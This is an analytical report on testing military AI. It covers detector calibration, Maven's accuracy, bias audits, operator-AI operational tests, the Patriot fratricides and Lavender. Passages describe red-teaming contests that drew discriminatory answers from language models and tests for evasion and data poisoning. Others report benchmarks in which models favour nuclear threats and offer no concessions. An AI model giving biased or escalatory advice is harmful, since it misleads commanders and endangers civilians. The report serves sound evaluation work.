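An analyst in a hurry will probably read a detector's confidence score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the box it has drawn contains a vehicle. That reading is correct only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 contain vehicles, about 60% of those it scores at 0.6, and so on. To check, testers group the boxes by score and calculate what share of each group contains vehicles.

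A well-calibrated system can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. But poor calibration makes an inaccurate system more dangerous, because people don't get the low-confidence warning that would have made them check again.

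In 2021, Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, had described an experimental target recogniser that did well on images from one angle and badly on images from another. On the unfamiliar images, its confidence was about 90%, but it was right perhaps 25% of the time. These figures come from one official's account of an experiment and are best treated as approximate. The pattern is plausible, however, because nothing in ordinary training forces a model's confidence to fall when its input is unfamiliar.

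Calibration can also fail when objects look exactly as they did in testing. Suppose that testers calibrate the vehicle detector on a set in which half the objects are vehicles, and the brigade then uses it where only one in 200 is. A box with a score of 0.9 then has only about a 4% chance of containing a vehicle, because the score reflects the proportion of vehicles in the test set. Engineers can correct this fairly easily by rescaling the scores, but they need a reasonable estimate of how common vehicles are in the new area, and preferably some labelled footage from there.

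### Maven against human analysts

The best-known public comparison between a military detector and people is Bloomberg's 2024 report that Maven had identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. According to Kane and Chaudhry, both figures came from the same evaluations by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps.

A difference of 24 percentage points is unlikely to be luck. If Maven and the analysts had each been tested on just 100 independent objects, chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. The gap is harder to interpret, because Kane and Chaudhry don't give the number of images, the kinds of object, the weather or the time the analysts had. A single percentage also doesn't show whether Maven's errors were mostly missed objects, false alarms or wrong labels, which have very different consequences for targeting.

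The corps was evaluating its own project. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how the corps used its Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop the Maven Smart System with technology companies. If anything, this makes the result more credible, because the corps had little reason to make the system look worse than it was.

Accuracy in each type of terrain and weather probably matters more than average accuracy, which may not match performance in any of them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had difficulty with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

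The 2024 figure may also be badly out of date. In Maven's first field trial, in 2017, its accuracy on video from a small drone rose from about 60% to around 80% in just over a week, after several software updates, according to UAS Vision. The 2024 figure is lower, but the two tests may have involved quite different objects, cameras and places, so it doesn't show that Maven had got worse. Success on a public benchmark is an equally poor guide to accuracy in the field. As early as 2015, an image classifier made fewer errors than people on a standard set of photographs (4.94% against 5.1%), according to the National Academies committee.

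The 2024 figure is still the latest one available publicly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, says only in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has "successfully aided" objectives that include improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It is unclear from this whether the models have reached that level. Computer vision has improved quickly since 2024, so Maven may well match analysts by now on common vehicles in familiar terrain, but that is a guess. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has no independent way to check whether the gap between Maven and analysts has narrowed.

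The 2024 result wasn't a reason to switch Maven off. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point notes that algorithms can identify objects on a larger scale than people can without being more accurate. If analysts have time to examine a tenth of the incoming images, and the 2024 percentages are treated as recall, analysts working alone find 84% of the objects in that tenth, or about 8% of the total. Maven finds 60% of the total by searching all the images. A comparison on the same small set of images leaves out both this advantage and the false alarms that come with searching ten times as much imagery.

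### Acceptance criteria in the buying rules

A programme office that wants to put such measures in a contract needs guidance on what to ask for. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether it has that guidance. They took two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. One was for an AI system that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator. The other, included for comparison, was for conventional flight-planning software. They rated the guidance for the AI programme in five areas as "Explicit", "Partial" or "Absent".

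Only the guidance on testing was rated "Explicit". The rating was "Partial" for guidance on data, on cybersecurity and traceability, on managing the system through its life, and on human oversight. Even the "Explicit" rating depends on supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office, which covers the operating envelope and models whose results vary. The core rules are much less specific about how to decide whether an AI model has passed. Lugo and Davis warn that an office unaware of the supplementary guidance may use methods meant for conventional software. For the vehicle detector, that could mean checking a short list of cases once each and approving the model if every answer is right.

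The weaker rating for data also affects accuracy testing. The rules don't require planning documents to set a standard for label quality or to say how the programme will track versions of its datasets. An office could therefore follow good advice on metrics and still score its model against unreliable labels.

One person made all the study's ratings, and they concern documents for an imaginary programme, so they don't show how real offices behave. The list of principal documents also omits the Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI, so the study may understate what is mandatory for programmes that reach an operational test. Its main finding nevertheless fits the Department of Defense's acknowledgement on its website that formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI is "not yet available". The department tells testers to use the guidebook in the meantime.

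An "Explicit" rating doesn't supply a pass mark either. The brigade and its testers must still decide how many vehicles the detector may miss and how many false alarms an analyst can handle in an hour. If they don't write those numbers down before the test, the programme office can choose them after seeing the score, and an office with 30 days to field a model has a strong incentive to choose numbers the model has already met.

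## Finding bias in data, models and use

A detector can meet its pass mark and still make many of its mistakes about the same people or in the same kind of place. Bias here means systematic error that affects some groups, places or situations more than others. Testers look for it by scoring each group separately, which can be difficult because the groups most at risk often appear in the least footage.

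Writers define bias differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe a neutral usage, in which bias is any skew towards some characteristic or environment. For example, a self-driving car trained on London data will do better in London than elsewhere. Other writers use the word only for skews that are unfair to groups of people. Maven's poor results in the Philippine jungle count as bias only in the neutral sense, but civilians who live there still have reason to care about them.

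### How bias gets in

Training data can leave people out. If the footage shows nobody in a wheelchair, a detector may not register wheelchair users as people. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system that learns what a protected building looks like from Western churches and then has to recognise places of worship elsewhere. Even data that once matched the population can go out of date. According to SIPRI's 2025 follow-up report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the share of people with disabilities has been found to rise from about 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict.

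Labels are a less visible source of bias. Suppose the people who label drone video tag any group of young men with rifles as fighters, because their intelligence training led them to expect fighters. A model trained on those labels will also tag hunters as fighters, along with wedding guests firing into the air. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem if the same people labelled the test footage, because the model's mistakes will match theirs and count as correct. Training the model on more footage with the same labels will only raise its confidence scores for those mistakes.

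Developers also rely on proxies, which are observable things that stand in for something they can't observe. Nobody can see hostile status from the air, so a system might infer it from the use of prepaid phone cards or from movement in armed groups. But in some communities many civilians use prepaid phones. If a system uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are in a district, a poor district with few phones will look almost empty.

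A system that worked well in testing may work badly when a unit uses it in a different place. Experts at a SIPRI workshop considered a weapon that holds fire when it detects arms raised above the head. Surrender gestures vary between cultures, so such a weapon could attack people who were surrendering with a different gesture.

In targeting, these faults can kill civilians in two ways. The system may mark a civilian as a fighter, which can make that person the target. It may also miss civilians near a real target, so that the commander underestimates the harm a strike will do and may approve a strike, or a larger bomb, that a correct count would have ruled out. Missed civilians are probably harder to catch, because an analyst can check a person the system has marked but has no prompt to check a street where it has marked no one.

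Bias in surveillance can reinforce itself. Suppose two villages have equal numbers of arms smugglers, but a phone-based system directs four times as much surveillance at one of them. Analysts will find roughly four times as many smugglers there, and if developers add those findings to the training data, the data will appear to justify watching that village even more. In personnel decisions, the usual danger is that a model learns from past selections and repeats their biases. The harm to each person may be a lost promotion or an ignored complaint, but thousands of people may be affected, and few will know that software played a part.

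### Auditing for bias

An auditor first chooses which groups and conditions to compare, based on what is known about the place where the unit will operate. For a system that marks armed fighters in video, the list might include women, children, people on crutches and herders who carry rifles, each in daylight and at dusk. The auditor should finalize the list before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor can easily mistake a chance difference for bias or leave out a group with a bad score.

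The next step is to score each group separately. Suppose the test footage shows 1,000 people, of whom 50 belong to a hill community with its own style of dress:

| | People | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill community | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 870 | 91.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The system gets four in ten of the hill people wrong, but their results lower the overall score by only 1.6 percentage points, so a buyer who asked for an overall score of 90% would accept it.

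A system can also harm one group more than another even when it is equally accurate on both. It might be 90% accurate on each, but mistake civilians for fighters in one and fighters for civilians in the other. The auditor therefore compares each type of error, and above all the share of civilians in each group whom the system marks as hostile.

Some gaps will be due to chance. To find out how many cases are needed to tell, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two accuracies the auditor wants to distinguish. For groups of equal size, the number of independent cases in each is about

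n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real gap (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196, so an auditor needs about 200 labelled cases per group. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700 per group.

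Footage seldom includes that many people from a rare group. If a group makes up 5% of the people in the footage, labellers must work through about 4,000 people to find 200 of its members, and at 1% they need 20,000. A very large comparison group can bring the number needed from the rare group below 100, but 50 is still too few to detect a smaller gap reliably. In the test above, the drop to 60% is far too big to be luck, but if the hill community's true accuracy were 80%, the auditor would miss the gap roughly four times in ten. "No significant difference" would then be poor evidence that the system treats the community equally. It is more honest to report the range of true accuracies compatible with the score, which for 40 out of 50 is about 67% to 89%.

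Testing many groups creates the opposite problem of finding gaps that don't exist. With twenty groups and no real gaps, there is about a 64% chance that at least one comparison will look significant, if the comparisons are independent. Auditors can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison, but then they need even more cases. For rare groups, it is usually better to seek out footage deliberately or stage scenes with volunteers than to wait for enough cases to appear in a random sample.

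Once a performance gap between groups looks real, the auditor has to trace its cause, because the remedies differ. Counting the training images for a group shows whether it was scarce. To check the labels, a second team, preferably with people who know the region, can relabel a sample without seeing the first labels. Changing one feature at a time, such as clothing, shows which features affect the model's output. New footage fixes scarcity but not bad labels, and the developers may have to remove a bad proxy. They then retrain the model, and the auditor retests every group on fresh footage.

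Some gaps will remain. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores, whose status doesn't depend on how people behave around them. Some of the experts also noted that better data can mean more surveillance, since an army may have to collect far more information about a local population to represent it properly.

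A bias audit can also matter legally. SIPRI argues that the legality of biased targeting under the law of war depends largely on whether the attacker could reasonably have foreseen the error. A force can hardly call an error unforeseeable if an audit has measured the bias behind it. Skipping the audit isn't safe either, because a negligent failure to take precautions may itself be a breach. These arguments rest on a literature review, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. They explain well how bias could lead to unlawful attacks, but they don't measure how often it does.

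### Paying people to find bias

The Pentagon's best-known practical attempt to find bias was a contest, held from 29 January to 27 February 2024, in which the Chief Digital and AI Office invited the public to look for bias in a language model. Inside Defense reported that it was the first of two. The office's head, Craig Martell, said the results "could powerfully impact future DOD AI policies and adoption", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024).

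Contestants typed plausible but invented military requests into a chat window and reported answers that favoured or harmed a legally protected group. The first 35 to produce five valid findings competed for money. The winner, securingdev, reports in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* that the open-source model discriminated against pregnant women and regularly preferred companies run by men with English names. When asked to choose a diverse group for medical research, it tended to choose young men. It also gave biased answers about who should go to officer training and whose whistleblower complaint deserved priority.

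In one test, the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row. If it were choosing at random, the chance of that would be about one in a billion, far below the 0.06% ceiling that securingdev gives. But consistency alone doesn't show bias, because a model that always picked the three best candidates, or the first three on the list, would be just as consistent. The better evidence comes from securingdev's later method, which changes one factor and holds everything else constant.

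The judges had trouble deciding which findings counted. According to securingdev, they dismissed some because the model had hedged with words such as "may" or "likely", and others because the client didn't see bias in the answer. Nobody had written a scoring standard for such findings beforehand, so two judges could reasonably disagree about the same answer.

DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) describes a later, larger exercise in military medicine. More than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models on fictional cases. The models summarised patient notes and gave medical advice, and the participants recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Officials confirmed that some of these involved demographics, but gave few details and didn't name the models.

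Neither exercise produced an error rate. Contestants search for bad answers, so 800 findings could come from a model that fails constantly or from one that fails rarely under heavy questioning. Bounties are good for finding problems that auditors would not have thought to test for. The Pentagon planned to turn the medical findings into benchmark datasets. That would be the right next step, because testers could then ask every new model the same questions and count the failures.

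### Do language models lean towards escalation?

A language model that advises a headquarters might treat every ethnic group alike and still favour force too readily. Researchers have measured this bias toward force more thoroughly than most other biases in military AI, but they have done little to measure any of them. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that only about 2% of benchmarking studies on language models concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity.

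CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested what models recommend that states do in international crises. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the other models tested. The models also often recommended more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

In August 2026, a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues), tested eight models on 9,514 prompts, made by varying the country and wording in 151 scenarios. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options shuffled, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all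 of GLM's were threats. Gemini had the highest rates of both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%), so a single aggression score would misdescribe it.

To check whether the differences between models were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the models' names among answers to the same scenario 10,000 times and compared the real differences with the shuffled ones. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. So a model that looks moderate on one nuclear question may not be moderate on another. Auditors can use the same shuffling test on detectors.

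Individual answers were much less stable than these averages. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so two staff officers who ask a model the same question a minute apart may get different advice.

It is harder to say whether any of this is error. The scenarios have no correct answers, which is why Jensen and colleagues write of "tendencies". Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the researchers accept that such differences may be strategically appropriate. To call a tendency a bias, an auditor needs something to compare it with, such as the choices of experienced officers in the same scenarios. Bias is easier to identify when a model's advice changes with something that shouldn't affect it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far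 less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. An allied headquarters that works in several languages would have to test its models in each one.

One-off questions also don't show how a model behaves as a crisis develops. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had models lead opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. All of them made nuclear threats. Tactical nuclear use was less common and all-out nuclear war was rare, but no model offered even a symbolic concession when it was losing. At most, they reduced the violence. The lack of concessions seems more worrying in an adviser than a high rate of threats, because a commander who sees only the model's options might never be offered a compromise.

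### "Equitable" or "objective"

An auditor also needs to know which biases the Pentagon wants found, but its policies on this no longer agree. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, including "equitable", which it explains as taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".

In a January 2026 speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful" systems, used securely and within the law. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that his strategy left out the ethical principles. The principles still seem to be in place, as GAO in October still described Responsible AI as the approach that puts them into practice. But Hegseth has told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with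 his strategy, so the older wording may not last.

Trump's Memorandum 11 bars national security agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias", but the White House didn't define the phrase. The fullest explanation is in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It calls for "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", which means that developers shouldn't build in partisan judgements that the user didn't request. Agencies may ask vendors for evidence such as tests with pairs of politically opposed prompts. The office encourages agencies to apply this guidance to national security systems but doesn't require it. For those systems, it refers the Pentagon to that department's own Responsible AI strategy, which is based on the 2020 principles.

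There is a good argument for objectivity. An intelligence analyst needs to know which militia carried out a massacre, and a model that blurs the answer to avoid offence is dangerous. The difficulty is in measuring it. Mark Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities", and thought 90 days unrealistic for writing the benchmarks. The two policies would send an auditor to measure rather different things:

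| System | Audit for equitable treatment | Audit for objectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of armed fighters | Error rates for each group and place | Agreement with ground truth |
| Model that ranks officer candidates | Whether the ranking changes when only the name or sex does | Whether the ranking fits the evidence, and whether developers built in a preference |
| Model that summarises intelligence | Whether it describes the same act alike for different groups | Factual errors, stated uncertainty and answers to paired political prompts |

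For the detector, the dispute is mostly about wording, because a system that wrongly marks hill people as fighters is both untruthful and inequitable. But an objectivity auditor who checked only the overall score of 90% would pass it, and the 2026 policies don't direct the auditor to look further.

The policies do conflict in officer selection. Suppose past promotion boards chose men over equally able women. A model that accurately predicts the boards' decisions will also favor men, and one auditor could call it truthful while the other called it biased. If the developers adjust the rankings, the first auditor may object that this is ideological tuning. Much of this disagreement goes away if the army uses the model to predict how well candidates will perform as officers, rather than whom a board would have picked. If women then consistently perform better than predicted, the model is wrong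 by both auditors' standards.

A tendency to recommend nuclear threats is harder to classify. The 2020 phrase "unintended bias" is broad enough to include it, but an auditor applying the 2026 policies could easily leave it out, because a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike is neither a false statement nor obviously an ideological one.

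## Testing operators and AI together in realistic conditions

Bias audits and accuracy tests evaluate the model by itself. In service, analysts review the vehicle detector's alerts, pass some on to the commander and discard the rest. The alerts that reach the commander therefore depend on the analysts' judgement as well as on the model. CNAS warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

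Take the detector at its stricter setting, where it finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises about 100 false alarms. Analysts could turn the same alerts into very different reports, as these invented acceptance rates show:

| Analysts | Accept right alerts / wrong alerts | Vehicles reported | False alarms reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% / 10% | 76 | 10 | 88% |
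| Hurried | 98% / 60% | 78 | 60 | 57% |
| Distrustful | 50% / 2% | 40 | 2 | 95% |

The analysts who distrust the detector are nearly always right, but they discard half of what it found. A brigade can't tell from the detector's own score which of these results it will get, so it needs an operational test.

### How an operational test works

The Pentagon's rules for these tests are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual requires test agencies to examine how well people and an AI system work together, as well as how often the system is right. The agencies assess whether users can interpret the system's actions when it leaves its operating envelope, whether the instructions are good enough, and how much work the system can handle. They may also take cognitive and physiological measurements of the operators. The manual sets no pass marks for these assessments,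 so each agency has to decide what counts as adequate.

The operational test office lists the manual on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, show it as released policy in a set of rules that is still "evolving". It is unclear how strictly programmes have followed the manual since Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, because the Barrier Removal Board appears able to waive it. The manual excludes generative AI. It applies to the vehicle detector, which learned from labelled examples, but not to a language model that summarises the detector's reports.

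For the brigade in the wooded hills, testers would start by recruiting ordinary analysts from the unit and training them exactly as the unit will train everyone else. The vendor's engineers would get better results, but they won't be operating the detector in January. The testers would place every vehicle themselves, so they would know where each one is. Each analyst would work some shifts with the detector and some without it, on different footage, so that testers could compare the results.

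The pace of the test has to match the worst day the unit expects. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, DAU, calls for stressing a system to at least the limits of its mission profile. If the brigade expects 60 alerts an hour in a battle, the analysts should get 60 an hour for a whole night shift, with a commander asking for results. Testers also slow the video link and cut the radio to the unit that could confirm a sighting, so analysts who normally check an alert against a second source have to decide without one.

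An opposing team tries to beat both the detector and the analysts. It might put up decoys, note which ones produce alerts, and build more of those. The manual requires the related survivability tests to include evasion (attempts to deceive the model) and data poisoning (tampering with its training data). Testers can run the more dangerous or unusual situations in simulators with real operators.

Throughout the test, the testers record how many wrong alerts the analysts accept, how many correct ones they reject, and how long each decision takes. They also count the vehicles that both the detector and the analysts missed.

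The fewer wrong alerts a detector gives, the longer it takes to test whether analysts reject them. To show with 95% confidence that analysts accept fewer than 5% of wrong alerts, testers need them to review 59 wrong alerts without accepting any. If one alert in ten is wrong, the analysts must review about 590 alerts, which takes about ten hours at 60 an hour. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes nearly 100 hours. The testers also have to spread the work across many analysts, because 59 decisions by one careful person are little evidence of how the others would perform.

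Planting extra errors in the AI's output saves testing time but makes the analysts look better than they are. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who catches a mistake every few minutes stays alert for the next one. Testers can plant some errors but should keep errors about as rare as they will be in service.

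### Do people trust machines too much?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

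*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured both over-trust in AI and aversion to it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little tended to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

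In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for differences such as age and AI background, they estimated that cadets changed to a wrong answer in 8.3% of the rounds with wrong advice, against 18.2% for the comparison group. The study's headline rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are about half as large because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

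Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, which is probably far too high. They counted people as following the AI's advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of rounds in their calculation matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

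The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but training may not fully explain it. In practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this statistically and still found less automation bias among the cadets. But Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show what happens to attention overnight.

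Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That would be sensible in a real unit if the description were true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. This result matters for every other stage of assessment. If a programme office tells officers that a model is well tested when the tests covered an earlier version, well-trained officers may act on that claim most.

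A larger military study found that people trusted the machine less than they trusted other people. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, especially if many civilians might die, Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

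This finding is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to machines. But participants who approved fewer strikes didn't necessarily judge them better, since they may have rejected good targets along with bad ones. The extra detail could also have made participants more willing to approve mistakes. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A military analyst might likewise second-guess a detector's doubtful alerts but accept the ones it scores at 0.95 with little checking. That would be dangerous with a detector like the Air Force's experimental one, which was highly confident about unfamiliar images and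 usually wrong. Whether operators rely on an AI too much or too little depends heavily on the people and the task, so testers have to measure it for each system.

### The Patriot shootings

In 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, which shows what can happen when nobody tests operators and software together in realistic conditions. The Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar tracks, and in Iraq it operated largely automatically. It misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. It later misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

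Hawley (2007) calculated in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of eleven US Patriot engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi missiles. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. As with the vehicle detector, the share of false alarms was high because real targets were rare.

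The board also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that communications between air defence units were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". The automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

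Testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without an error to show that the rate was below one in 20,000. They needed far fewer to find the fault, because it was much more common on the test range. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that crews would have shot down friendly planes if they had been using real missiles.

The Army thus knew about the misclassification before the war. Hawley, who studied the shootings for the Army Research Laboratory, found that developers had assumed operators would compensate for it and that no one had tested this assumption. Warnings about the fault didn't reach the crews' training, which an Army inquiry criticised as "rote drills". Earlier evaluators had concentrated on displays and controls, and on collecting operators' opinions through questionnaires, but operators who don't understand a new function can't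 report what they have failed to notice.

The Army then nearly repeated the mistake. It developed new software to correct many of the problems from Iraq, and a unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 to test it. The trainers completed their scheduled events, but the crews didn't reach the required standard. Testers rewrote parts of the test to get around the crews' weaknesses, and simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley borrows GAO's term "hollow test" for a test that meets the requirement to hold one but from which people learn little about the system.

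Hawley's team also came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's release and leave the problems for later. The Army's evaluator could demand a repair plan from the equipment's managers, but judged that it had no authority to demand one from the training commands. The request for release mostly left out the human problems. An operational test can therefore show that a crew and its machine are unsafe together without anyone having to fix the problems on the crew's side.

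### Lavender

The hardest problem with the Patriot was a decision that took seconds. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli intelligence tool, is about whether officers who had more time used that time. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, that the army had used the tool to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Kane and Chaudhry put the figure at some 37,000. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024).

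One source quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, even though they knew that the system, Lavender, made errors in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews reports that the army approved Lavender for wide use after intelligence staff checked a random sample and found the system 90% accurate. An officer complained of constant pressure "to provide more targets".

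The IDF, Israel's military, denied to the Guardian that it used AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and officers to assess expected civilian harm case by case. The IDF later told the Washington Post, as quoted by Ynetnews, that such tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

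Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing the Post's investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required in an identification. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officers can have orders to verify every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each.

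If the reporting is right, the check was weak mostly because officers looked only at whether the target was male. That could remove women from the list, but it could not catch a man whom the system had confused with a militant, even if officers spent twenty minutes on it. A 10% error rate across 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrong names. The army reportedly sampled Lavender's output, but there is no public figure for how many wrong names its officers removed, so outsiders cannot judge the safeguard.

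### How much time a reviewer has

The pace of US operations now raises the same question. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing Bloomberg, report that Central Command used Maven extensively against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used it to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes over 38 days and Project Maven for a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour.

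At that rate, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. To give each one ten minutes, a headquarters would need 1,000 × 10 / 60, or about 167 reviewers, all working without a break. The other figures are much less extreme if the work is spread evenly over the day:

| Pace | Decisions an hour | Time for each with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
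| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 14 | 4.2 minutes | 3 |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 42 | 86 seconds | 7 |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 208 | 17 seconds | 35 |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 167 |

Seven people on duty at a time could have given each of the first 1,000 targets in Iran ten minutes, so these figures don't show that the United States rubber-stamped them. The public record doesn't show how many reviewers there were or how long they took. The calculation is rough, because targets arrive in bursts and each may need several decisions. Ten minutes may be far too short, because US doctrine requires staff to positively identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

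Staffing could easily become the limit on target review, since one of Maven's selling points is that it needs fewer people. Before 2026, twenty people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If ten of the twenty were on duty and did nothing but review targets, each reviewer would have just under three minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day, and 36 seconds at 1,000 an hour.

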